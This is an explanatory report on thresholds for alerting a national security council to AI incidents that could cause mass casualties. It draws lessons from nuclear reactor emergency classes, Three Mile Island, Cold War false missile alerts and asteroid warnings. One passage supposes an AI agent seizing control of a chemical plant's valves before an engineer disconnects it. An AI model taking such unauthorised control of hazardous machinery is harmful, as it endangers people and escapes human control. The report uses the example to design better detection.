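# Thresholds for Notifying a National Security Council of AI Incidents That Could Cause Mass Casualties

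## How news of an emergency reaches a national security council

A national security council is the body in which a head of government and senior ministers or officials decide how to respond to threats to the state. Its name and powers vary by country. A staff prepares its papers and follows up its decisions, and duty officers in a watch centre read incoming reports day and night. Most emergencies never reach the council, because local services or a single ministry can deal with them.

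Someone has to judge which incidents should reach the council. An escalation threshold is the condition that obliges or permits an official to pass news of an incident to a higher level. Governments have written some of these thresholds into laws and manuals and left others to custom. For artificial intelligence, the question is what should make an official tell the council about an incident before anyone has died.

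### The council, its staff and its watch centre

Congress created the U.S. National Security Council in 1947 to advise the President on how domestic, foreign and military policy fit together. The White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a memorandum President Trump signed on his first day back in office, lists eleven members: the President and Vice President, the secretaries of State, Treasury, Defense, Energy and the Interior, the Attorney General, the White House chief of staff, the National Security Adviser, and the director of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The list includes an official dedicated to pandemics but none dedicated to AI. The same council meets under another name, with two more members, for homeland security matters.

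Strictly, the National Security Council is the meeting of Cabinet-level officials chaired by the President, as the Belfer Center explains, though people in Washington often use "the NSC" to mean the staff. Mostly the same officials meet as the Principals Committee, chaired by the National Security Adviser, and their deputies have a committee below that. The adviser controls the agenda and attendance list for both the council and the Principals Committee, and decides whether to include items that members propose. Telling the adviser is therefore a separate step from telling the council, and the memorandum sets no level of harm at which the adviser must tell the council.

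A council's working practice can differ greatly from its organization chart. Slattery, Pamuk and Landay (2026), in *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up*, reported that Marco Rubio was serving as both Secretary of State and acting National Security Adviser, and that most of the council's staff had no part in key decisions. While that situation lasts, a report of an emergency can reach the staff without reaching anyone who makes decisions. The reporters suggested that a reshuffle then under way might restore some of the council's influence.

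Britain's National Security Council is a Cabinet committee. The Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership*, last updated on 23 September 2026, names the Prime Minister as chair and, as members, the First Secretary of State, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the foreign, home and defence secretaries, the Attorney General and the security minister. The National Security Secretariat staffs the council. Acute emergencies usually go instead to COBR, a committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where it meets. COBR has no fixed membership; the chair invites whichever ministers the crisis calls for. Canada has a similar division, with a National Security Council and a separate Incident Response Group (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). In such countries, ministers might well meet to discuss an urgent report about an AI system without the council itself meeting.

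The best-known watch centre is the White House Situation Room, which President Kennedy set up in 1961 after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion showed how poorly information reached him. *A National Nerve Center*, a 1997 insider account by Donley, O'Leary and Montgomery, describes a staff of about thirty in five watch teams. A typical team had three duty officers, a communications assistant and an intelligence analyst. The Washington Examiner's *What happens in the Situation Room?* gives a more recent figure of 130 staff, still with five watch teams. When an emergency occurs, the duty officers compare information with other operations centres and then telephone key officials one after another. The National Security Adviser is responsible for informing the President, and a written note follows, sometimes with a map or a photograph. Larry Pfeiffer, who worked there, told a George Mason University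 (2026) podcast that a shift could go from routine monitoring to full crisis almost at once.

Departments also run watch centres, and a call to the White House often starts in one. The centre at ASPR, the preparedness arm of the US health department, keeps a 24-hour watch even at its lowest level of activation.

### One report, link by link

Records of the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, give the times for one such chain of notifications. According to the chronology of the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, the accident began at 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The company declared a site emergency at 6:50 and told the state's emergency agency at 7:02. From 7:10 it tried to reach the regulator's regional office, whose duty officer and deputy director were both on their way to work when the beeper sounded. The message waited until the switchboard opened at 7:45.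 By then the company had raised the declaration to a general emergency. The regional office called the control room at 7:50, classified the event at 7:55 and alerted headquarters at 8:00. Atomic Archive's *Three Mile Island* reports that the White House was notified at 9:15.

The news took five and a quarter hours to reach the White House. The company took almost three hours to declare an emergency, and the unanswered call added thirty-five minutes. After the regulator got the message, it took another ninety minutes for the White House to find out. A rule that bound only the regulator, however strict, could not have shortened the delay inside the plant.

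News of an AI incident would probably follow a similar route. An engineer at a company notices a problem, the company tells an agency, and the agency's operations centre calls the White House or its counterpart. A duty officer there alerts the staff and the national security adviser, who decides whether to tell the President or convene the principals. At each step, someone may decide that the news is not worth passing on, or may fail to find the right telephone number.

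*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides preparedness into three parts. Threat detection means that government officials receive the relevant information. Threat escalation means that they recognise it as threatening and pass it to senior officials. Threat response means that officials can intervene effectively and in time. Under these definitions, a danger that an engineer has reported only to colleagues has not been detected, because the government does not yet know about it.

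Their account of where reports can stall is most useful on escalation. A junior official may receive a worrying report and not know whom to tell. A senior official may dismiss it because they don't know enough about the field to see why a system that is very good at AI research could be a security problem. Or the senior official may be alarmed and still not know whom to contact. On detection, they point out that the executive order then in force required developers to share the results of safety tests, but didn't cover dangerous abilities that engineers noticed in other ways partway through development. On response, they warn that officials have few options once someone has stolen or leaked a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

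All of this comes from invented scenarios, so it is evidence of where a report could stop, not of how often one does. The proposed remedies include a hotline with trained staff, written "triggers" for emergency plans, and an office that would alert the President and the President's security advisers, with the pandemic office as one model.

British doctrine guards against a single broken link by having several ways in. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's crisis manual, lists five routes by which the Cabinet Office typically hears of an incident:

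- a report from a department or agency;
- an alert from the National Security Watchkeepers, who keep a 24-hour watch;
- an incident crossing a threshold that an existing plan has set in advance;
- a direct report from local responders;
- the Cabinet Office's own monitoring of the media and other open sources.

Officials then assess the incident and inform ministers if they think it is serious enough. If it meets the tests for activating COBR, they advise the Prime Minister's Office, which decides whether to do so. Notification therefore does not require a meeting or commit the government to further action.

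### What a threshold consists of

A complete threshold needs six components. For example, a hypothetical rule might require the head of security at an AI company to telephone the government's watch centre within one hour of judging it more likely than not that an incident will kill at least a hundred people. The measure is deaths, the level is a hundred, and the required confidence is "more likely than not". The reporting clock, the time allowed between a stated starting point and notification, is one hour from the judgement. The recipient is the watch centre, and the judge is the head of security.

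Small changes to when the clock starts, who receives the report, who makes the judgement or how confident they must be can matter more than the headline number. Because the clock starts at the judgement, a company can delay the call indefinitely by investigating slowly; starting it at discovery would close that gap. If the report went to a regulator, it would have to pass through one more body before reaching the council. If an agency made the judgement, the decision would no longer rest with someone whose employer may suffer from the answer, but the agency would know less. Under the confidence requirement, a 60 per cent chance of a hundred deaths meets the rule but a 10 per cent chance of ten thousand does not, although its expected toll is more than sixteen times as large.

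Thresholds also differ in the kind of fact that sets them off. The table gives the four main kinds.

| Kind | Condition for notifying | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Realised-harm threshold | A stated amount of harm has occurred | Ten people have died from the same contaminated food |
| Forecast-harm threshold | Harm of a stated size is likely enough, whether or not any has occurred | Forecasters expect a storm to flood a city next week |
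| Event-type trigger | A listed kind of event has happened, whatever harm it has done | A doctor confirms one case of smallpox |
| Official discretion | A responsible person thinks the matter warrants it | A duty officer wakes the adviser over an unexplained report |

A threshold based on realised harm is the easiest to check, but it leads to the latest notification. A threshold based on forecast harm allows earlier notification if someone can make the forecast with some accuracy. An event-type trigger spares officials from estimating harm, but it covers only events that someone thought to list beforehand. Discretion lets officials report events that nobody foresaw, but it is only as good as their knowledge, and Wasil and colleagues expect that knowledge to be a problem with AI.

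<br>

Real arrangements mix these kinds of trigger. The UK government's manual in effect uses an event-type trigger for terrorist attacks, which meet the threshold for central involvement immediately. Its definition of an emergency also covers anything that "causes or may cause serious damage" to human welfare, the environment or national security, so a forecast can qualify, such as severe weather expected in seven days. Its guiding thresholds for COBR include consequences across the nation and in several sectors, a rare event unlike those in existing plans, and demands beyond what the lead department can co-ordinate, but they do not include a casualty figure.

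In the 1990s, the Situation Room's threshold for after-hours calls depended on trust among the adviser, the council's executive secretary and the room's director. Donley and colleagues give the example of a foreign head of state who dies in the middle of the night. If no American is in danger and the President doesn't need to act, a call at 5 a.m. may be soon enough. The decision to call depends on whether waiting would deprive the President of the chance to make a decision, and very little on the size of the event, so an incident can warrant a call before anyone has died.

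### Two ways to get it wrong

An official can err by notifying the council of something that turns out not to matter, or by failing to notify it of something that does. Needless notifications take up the time of people who have very little, and enough of them will lead those people to stop paying attention. In 1997 the Situation Room was already routing nearly a thousand messages a day to the council's staff, and Donley and colleagues remark that there is always more intelligence than senior officials have time to read. A missed notification delays the government's response and sometimes removes the chance to do anything useful.

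The UK government has no presumption in favour of activating COBR, but advises that in cases of doubt it is generally better to activate it and stand it down later. Calling ministers together and diverting departments' staff is far more disruptive than one telephone call to an adviser, so doubt that justifies activating COBR ought to justify the call too. This argument weakens as calls become more frequent, and how far it holds for AI depends on the rates of false and missed alarms.

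### Mass casualties, AI incidents and near misses

"Mass casualties" means deaths and serious injuries on a scale that exceeds ordinary emergency response. There is no agreed number because the capacity to respond varies by place. Thirty people with severe burns would overwhelm a rural hospital but might be manageable for the hospitals of a large city. A national government has more resources than either, so it could reasonably set a higher number, or a lower one if the same thing seemed likely to happen again. Lawmakers need a figure so that companies can tell when a duty applies to them. Several American AI laws and bills use about fifty people killed or seriously injured. Such a figure sets what is measured and the level, but not the other four components.

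Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or creates a risk of it. Laws define the term more narrowly. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a particular harm but did not cause it.

Thresholds that count casualties can fail to catch near misses. If an AI agent gained control of the valves at a chemical plant and an engineer disconnected it before any of them opened, nobody would be hurt and a realised-harm threshold would not be met. A forecast confined to that plant would also be near zero, because the danger there would have passed by the time anyone wrote a report. A trigger that listed unauthorised control of hazardous machinery would still catch the event, as would an official who asked how many other plants were running the same agent.

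## Reactor accidents: alarms tied to the state of the plant

American nuclear plants raise the alarm based on the condition of the reactor, so the government can learn of an accident before radiation has harmed anyone. A reactor's fuel gives off heat even after the reactor shuts down, and must be cooled with water. If the water runs low, the fuel overheats and its metal casing fails, releasing radioactive gas into the cooling water. The gas endangers the public only if it then escapes the sealed containment building around the reactor. Instruments inside the plant can track much of this process by measuring pressure, temperature, water level and radiation. At Three Mile Island, the first fuel rods ruptured about two hours after the first failure.

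### Four emergency classes

The company that runs a plant assigns each emergency to one of four classes. The NRC's *Emergency Classification* describes them as follows. The dose guides in the last column are the Environmental Protection Agency's protective action guides, the projected doses at which officials advise people to take shelter or leave.

| Class | Condition of the plant | Expected release beyond the site |
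|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety could decline, or there are signs of a security threat | None that calls for action, unless safety systems degrade further |
| Alert | Safety has declined or could decline substantially, or a security event could threaten staff or equipment | Minimal, and far below the dose guides |
| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will, or deliberate damage could make them fail | Below the dose guides |
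| General emergency | The core has suffered substantial damage or shortly will, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Above the dose guides |

Higher emergency classes require the operator to be more confident of the danger. An operator can declare an unusual event if safety might suffer, but a site area emergency requires actual or likely major failures, and a general emergency requires actual or imminent core damage. The operator can therefore report a remote danger without predicting a disaster, and raise the class as evidence comes in.

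If attackers take control of a plant from its staff, the company declares a general emergency, the highest class, even if the reactor is undamaged.

Each class also requires certain actions. At an alert, emergency workers get ready and outside authorities start receiving current information. At a site area emergency, monitoring teams go out and the people who would run an evacuation take up their posts. A general emergency triggers protective measures that officials chose in advance.

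Companies seldom declare the upper emergency classes. American plants declared 29 unusual events and three alerts in 2013, and nothing more serious, according to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47* from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. A White House duty officer notified only of alerts and above would have received three calls that year.

### From an instrument reading to a class

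Staff could disagree during an emergency about what a phrase like "substantially degrade" covers. Plants therefore use emergency action levels, which are specific readings or observable conditions matched beforehand to an emergency class. When one of these is met, the person in charge declares that class without having to estimate how many people the accident might hurt.

The general emergency at Three Mile Island predates the present system but shows how a reading inside a plant can lead to a declaration. At 7:20 a.m. a monitor high in the containment building reached 8 rem an hour. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a few hundred in a short time can kill.) Lead shielding let only a hundredth of the radiation reach the monitor, so the staff estimated the true level at about 800 rem an hour. The station manager, Gary Miller, declared a general emergency at 7:24.

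The first survey team reported from the island's downwind shore at 7:48. It had found less than a thousandth of a rem an hour, and a second team soon got similarly low readings on the road along the river's eastern bank. The declaration came 24 minutes before anyone had measured radiation outside the buildings. A threshold based on the dose the public had received would not have been met, although the reactor's core was by then badly damaged.

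### The reporting clocks

When a company declares any of the four classes, it first notifies the state and local agencies, which would have to carry out any evacuation. It must notify the NRC's operations centre immediately afterwards, and within an hour of the declaration. Section 50.72 of the federal nuclear regulations sets these limits (*Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, eCFR, as of July 2026). For an alert or a more serious class, the company must also switch on a data link to the NRC within the same hour. Plants licensed under the newer Part 53 have the same duty to report a declaration (*Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*).

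Lesser events have clocks of their own:

- one hour, if staff depart from the plant's licensed operating limits under the rule that allows this in an emergency;
- four hours, if the protection system trips a running reactor, if emergency cooling water enters the reactor or should have entered it, or if the company plans a news release about a matter of health or safety;
- eight hours, if the main safety barriers are seriously degraded, if a fault could have stopped an essential safety system from working, or if the control room loses much of its instrumentation or its contact with the outside.

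The eight-hour list includes near misses. Companies must report a fault to the NRC if it could have kept the reactor from shutting down, even if nobody needed to shut it down at the time. They must also report listed events that they discover up to three years after they happened.

The time limit for reporting an emergency starts only when the company declares one, so separate rules on emergency plans require it to declare promptly once signs of an emergency appear. The four-hour and eight-hour limits start when the event occurs. A company that wrongly decides it has no emergency must therefore still report that its reactor tripped.

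The NRC says it wants these calls immediately because it may need to act, or may need accurate information to answer a worried public. Most reported events are routine, and the NRC handles them without activating its incident response programme.

After the first call, the company must immediately report any worsening of the event, any change of emergency class, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". An operator who cannot explain the plant's readings must therefore report that without waiting for a diagnosis.

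The reporting chain in Section 50.72 ends at the NRC, and the rule sets no emergency class at which anyone must call the White House. In 1979, the NRC made that call.

### Three Mile Island, hour by hour

*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the President's Commission's official account of the day, explains why the company took nearly three hours to declare an emergency.

Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m., and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds later. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and should have closed almost at once, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, more than a third of what it held.

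The operators had plenty of evidence of a leak. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, too many to be useful. At 4:11 one signalled high water in the containment building's sump. The pipe leading from the valve reached 285°F, and under a written procedure 200°F was a sign that the valve was open. But the pipe had already been running hot for some time because of a small leak, so the crew no longer took heat there as a warning.

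Their training also misled them, because it had taught them to worry about too much water in the system. One gauge showed the water level rising as steam pushed water out of the core, so they cut back the emergency cooling. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, told the inquiry that he had never seen the level so high while the pressure was so low. Soon after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam, and the operators turned them off.

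At around 6:00, as fuel rods were rupturing, Kunder joined a conference call with managers and an engineer from the reactor's manufacturer. The engineer asked whether anyone had shut the backup valve behind the relief valve. The operators shut it at 6:22. The inquiry could not establish whether the question prompted them, because one operator remembered the idea coming from a supervisor on the next shift. Either way, someone new to the problem may have spotted what a tired crew had missed for two hours.

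Radiation readings rose quickly after 6:30. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the twelve-foot core was above the water. The staff declared a site emergency at about that time.

The Harrisburg radio station WKBO ran the story on its 8:25 newscast, after its traffic reporter heard on a CB radio that police and firefighters were mobilising. The Associated Press sent its first report at 9:06, nine minutes before the NRC told the White House.

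The staff kept misjudging the accident for the rest of the day. Miller knew by 8:00 that some fuel was damaged, but he testified that he hadn't really believed the core had been uncovered to any great extent. At 1:50 p.m. hydrogen exploded inside the containment building. People in the control room heard a thud and thought it was a ventilation damper slamming shut. They dismissed the spike on the pressure chart as a possible instrument fault, and nobody recognised the explosion until late the next day.

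Other errors overstated the danger. An air sample taken at 9:22 in the nearby town of Goldsboro appeared to contain radioactive iodine, and a state engineer announced this at a press conference. A more sensitive analysis later found none.

President Carter had trouble reaching Pennsylvania's governor by telephone. According to PBS, Carter ordered dedicated lines to connect the White House, the NRC and the state capital.

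### What the rules adopted afterwards changed

In February 1980 the NRC added section 50.72 to its regulations, effective immediately. It originally gave companies one hour to telephone the operations centre after any listed event. The four standard classes also date from the overhaul of emergency planning that followed the accident.

Under today's rules, the company would have had four hours to report the 1979 automatic shutdown, until 8:00, and one hour to report the site emergency, until 7:50, since the NRC's chronology puts that declaration at 6:50. The regional office was notified at 7:45, within both limits, so these deadlines alone would not have informed the government any sooner.

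The other changes would have helped more. The company's call reached an answering service, whereas a modern plant is connected directly to an operations centre staffed around the clock. The alert class covers events that could substantially reduce safety, and a leak into the containment building would plausibly have qualified. If the plant had declared an alert at 4:11, when the sump alarm sounded, the NRC would have heard by 5:11, about two and a half hours earlier than it did. The data link would then have let engineers elsewhere see the odd combination of high level and low pressure.

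That estimate assumes the operators would have acted on the sump alarm, but on the day of the accident they received the alarm and did not understand it. An emergency action level reduces this problem because it depends only on whether a reading has passed a set threshold. It does not help if the crew distrusts the reading, as happened with the hot pipe.

### Telling other countries, and telling the public

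A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only two days later, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. That September, states responded by adopting the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The convention applies when an accident involving one of a state's nuclear facilities or activities has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed a border, or may cross one, in a way that could matter for another country's radiological safety. The state must then notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

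This forecast-harm threshold is low, since "likely" and "may" are enough to meet it. But the convention sets no radiation dose or deadline in hours, and the state where the accident happened decides whether the conditions hold. That state may have reasons to play the accident down. An American plant operator has similar reasons, but it also has a list of readings that require a report and a regulator that can punish it for not reporting. The convention also doesn't cover an accident whose effects stay inside one country, however many people it might kill there.

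The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), by contrast, grades events from 1 to 7 so that governments can explain their seriousness to the public. The grade depends on factors such as the amount of radioactive material released, people's exposure to radiation and the damage to safety barriers, and some of these take a long time to establish. Japanese authorities gave the 2011 Fukushima accident a provisional rating and raised it as their estimates of the release grew.

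A security council that waited for a settled INES rating would be notified far too late. The rating is meant to describe the event, so it can be revised without much harm. An emergency class has to be good enough to act on while the operators are still confused, but it need not correctly predict how the accident will end.

### Why these thresholds work

Engineers have studied reactor failures long enough to specify, years before an accident, which pressure or radiation levels mean the fuel is damaged or at risk of damage. They don't have to know how many people would die, which would depend on the wind, the containment building and the speed of an evacuation. Operators can't predict any of these at the start of an accident.

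A reactor's instruments are already running when something goes wrong. At Three Mile Island they recorded the leak, the heat and the hydrogen explosion, although people misread all three. The inquiry could reconstruct the accident from those records, and engineers could use the reconstruction to write better action levels.

Because plants are licensed, it is also clear who must make the call. The company needs the NRC's permission to operate, and each of the four men on shift that night held an NRC licence. The inquiry concluded that their training had helped to turn a minor fault into a serious accident, so licensing had not guaranteed competence. But it allowed the regulator to require new training, emergency classes and telephone lines at every plant in the country.

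Of these three supports, the physics would be the hardest to reproduce for AI. Several AI proposals borrow the ranked classes from nuclear rules, but nobody can yet say which measurement at an AI company corresponds to a damaged core. A government could require instruments and name a responsible person much sooner.

The nuclear rules also require reports of some events that are on no list. A plant's operator must report within eight hours if the plant is in an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly reduces safety, meaning a state that nobody has studied. The operator must also report behaviour that the staff don't understand. Both duties still rely on engineers who know how the plant normally behaves.

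The NRC is now loosening parts of the system. In July 2026 it proposed letting every type of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, in which a company shows that its plan achieves the required results but has more freedom in how it does so (NRC, 2026). The final rule was expected in December, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a separate September proposal to update how non-emergency events are reported. In an earlier paper, *Proposed Rule*, NRC staff had argued for dropping reports that are unimportant to safety, need no prompt action or duplicate other records.

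Fewer routine calls would let the operations centre focus more on serious ones. But the NRC could lose a backstop, because some of the routine reports reach it when a company has failed to recognise that it has an emergency. The NRC can judge which reports it can do without because it has more than four decades of them to review.

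## Missile and asteroid warnings: alarms tied to probability

Reactor instruments measure an accident that has already begun, but missile and asteroid warnings come before any harm. The people watching must therefore judge how likely an impact is before they alert senior officials. Officers watching for Soviet missiles had minutes to do this, while astronomers usually have years.

### Three conferences

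In the late Cold War, the American warning system centred on NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. A missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive from the Soviet Union, and could take less from a submarine. Four command posts assessed the data: NORAD's own, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, its backup in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers.

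When the data were threatening or merely ambiguous, the posts conferred by telephone. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes three levels of conference and gives the number of times each was held.

| Conference | Who joined | What led to it | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
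| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | A detection, ambiguous data or a change to the sensors | 3,850, of which 147 concerned a possible threat to North America |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | NORAD's commander judged that a threat was possible | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the President | The threat persisted | None, then or earlier |

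How far an alarm escalated depended largely on the missile's direction. The Soviet Union test-fired 50 to 60 missiles a year, according to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense to President Carter. Duty officers quickly dismissed most of them because the tracks led away from North America. In March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Launches there were not unusual, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), but the area that one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, which triggered a threat assessment conference.

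The President joined only at the last stage, but in practice the council's staff could learn of an alarm at the second, while he and the National Security Adviser were asleep. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, listened in on the conference of 3 June 1980 and called it "eerie", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. The group's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes another occasion, when the Pentagon's command centre telephoned him to report a submarine missile launch off Oregon. The alarm was false, but the call left him wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

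### 9 November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, but the attack was a simulation. Test data had entered the live warning computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains.

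The alarm escalated to a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post for nuclear war, though the President was not aboard. Within minutes, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers had reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations, and neither showed an attack.

Senator Hart later asked NORAD why nobody had told the President or the Secretary of Defense at the time. NORAD's officers answered that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders had not known about it. The officers had judged the probability well, but they had also launched armed aircraft, and another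 government might have reacted to those. The White House therefore had a reason to know at once, even though the officers doubted the warning.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted on it.

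On 3 June the fault lasted longer. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) and the senators' report together describe what happened. At 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC called NORAD, whose screens showed no missiles. In less than two minutes SAC told its bomber crews to start their engines anyway, because the aircraft would have had very little time to escape a real attack.

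Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also began to show 200 missiles. The duty officer there convened a missile display conference. The screen then showed 220 missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. By then every post was convinced that the data were wrong, and Hart and Goldwater explain that the purpose was to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But a conference at that level also triggered precautions. Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, then stayed up for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

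NORAD then ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and on the afternoon of 6 June false missiles appeared on the displays again. SAC's crews started their engines again. A missile display conference met within two minutes, NORAD said it had no confidence in the displays, and the alarm rose no further. GAO appears to be mistaken in listing this as a fifth threat assessment conference, since the Pentagon's account to Carter mentions only a display conference, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, places the alarm below that level.

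The officers had three reasons to disbelieve the warning on 3 June: the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers.

One of these alarms nearly reached the President. Robert Gates, a former member of the council's staff, retold Brzezinski's account in a memoir. Odom telephoned at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the President would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation, but he waited for a second call to confirm the launch and the targets. In that call, Odom put the number at 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979 in 2012, while Kimball (2019)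 dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits a three o'clock call, since the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Brzezinski was applying a personal threshold by planning to tell the President only about a confirmed launch.

### What the counts show

Duty officers held about seven display conferences a day over those eighteen months. About one in 26 concerned a possible threat to North America, and about one in 37 of those went on to a threat assessment, so higher-ranking officials joined four times in the whole period. Because the process was staged, NORAD could keep its sensors sensitive enough to pick up almost anything. A false detection usually took up only a few minutes of a duty officer's time.

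It also let SAC take precautions before anyone had determined whether the alarm was real. Starting a bomber's engines was easy to reverse, and no bomber taxied or took off in June.

Because no attack occurred, the counts include many false alarms but cannot measure how often a real attack would be missed. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether controllers who were good at spotting bad data could have recognised a real attack that arrived just after bad data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

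Checking a second sensor helps because two sensors rarely fail together. If each gives a false signal on one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both will do so on only one day in ten thousand. The satellites and radars suited this purpose because the satellites detected the heat of a motor, while the radars detected the position of a solid object.

The arithmetic fails when both signals have the same cause. In November 1979 the simulated attack appeared on the screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon at the same time because all three were receiving false data from the same computers. In June 1980 the fault was in the link between NORAD and the other posts, and NORAD had no display showing what it was sending them. Officers at those posts could see that nothing had been launched because they received some of the satellite and radar data directly. Afterwards NORAD added a display, and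 SAC told its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct data before alerting the crews.

People who studied these alarms disagreed about how dangerous they had been. The senators concluded that the June incidents had not brought the country at all close to nuclear war. In 1985 a GAO witness told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officers might have gone further if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or happened during a crisis. Low tension helped in November 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The senators seem right about the June incidents, but those incidents can't show what the same officers would have done during a confrontation.

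### When NASA must tell the White House

Unlike the nuclear regulator's accident-reporting rules, which require notice only to the regulator, NASA's rule for asteroids requires notice to the National Security Council. NASA's *Notification and Communications Regarding Potential Near-Earth Object Threats* (2017) lists the offices to notify in order of priority. The first is the council's Director for Space Policy, and the second is the Assistant Director for Space and Aeronautics at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. NASA's Administrator is responsible for notifying the Executive Office of the President, where both officials work. The duty officer at the National Military Command Center is third, followed by military commands, the Department of State and, only if the object would affect American territory, the Department of Homeland Security.

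The directive sets no numerical threshold for notification. NASA's Planetary Defense Officer decides whether to notify, based on the object's estimated size and either the likelihood of impact or the distance of closest approach. NASA's public website gave a threshold of more than a 1 per cent chance of impact over the next 50 years.

The International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group use the same probability threshold. The network links observatories and space agencies, and the advisory group is where those agencies discuss how to deflect or destroy an asteroid. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review written for NASA, gives their criteria.

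| Body | Chance of impact | Size | Time horizon | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Above 1 per cent | The officer's judgement | 50 years | Notify the White House, Congress and other agencies |
| Warning network | Above 1 per cent | Above 10 metres | None stated | Warn of the predicted impact |
| Planning group | Above 1 per cent | Above 50 metres | 50 years | Begin planning possible space missions |

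The object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 injured more than 1,500 people. It was about 20 metres across, which is large enough to meet the warning network's size threshold but not the planning group's.

The National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) holds that even an impact decades away justifies a prompt call, because officials must decide early to make use of a long warning. For very short warnings, the report's working group established that NASA need not wait for White House approval before telling other agencies.

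### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed closest to Earth. Astronomers soon estimated that it had about a 0.05 per cent chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Within days it reached level 1 on the Torino Scale, which combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do. Two or three asteroids a year reach that level, and they usually drop back to zero after a few more observations.

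This asteroid's impact probability kept rising, and by 27 January 2025 three centres, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency and one in Italy, agreed that it had passed 1 per cent. The asteroid was then thought to be 40 to 90 metres across, which put it at level 3. No object had been rated that high since 2004.

At 8:57 p.m. the next day, Kelly Fast, NASA's acting Planetary Defense Officer, emailed the other agencies that the chance was 1.2 per cent. Borzych lists recipients at the White House science office, the emergency management agency, the Space Force and the State Department, and one at "NCC/EOP", which may be a misprint for the National Security Council. A new administration had taken office eight days earlier, and NASA had some trouble working out whom to contact. On 29 January the warning network notified the United Nations, the first time it had done so outside an exercise.

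NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February, while the European and Italian centres estimated 2.8 and 2.3 per cent. Two days later, NASA's estimate was well below 1 per cent. On 24 February, Fast told everyone on the earlier lists that it had fallen to 0.004 per cent.

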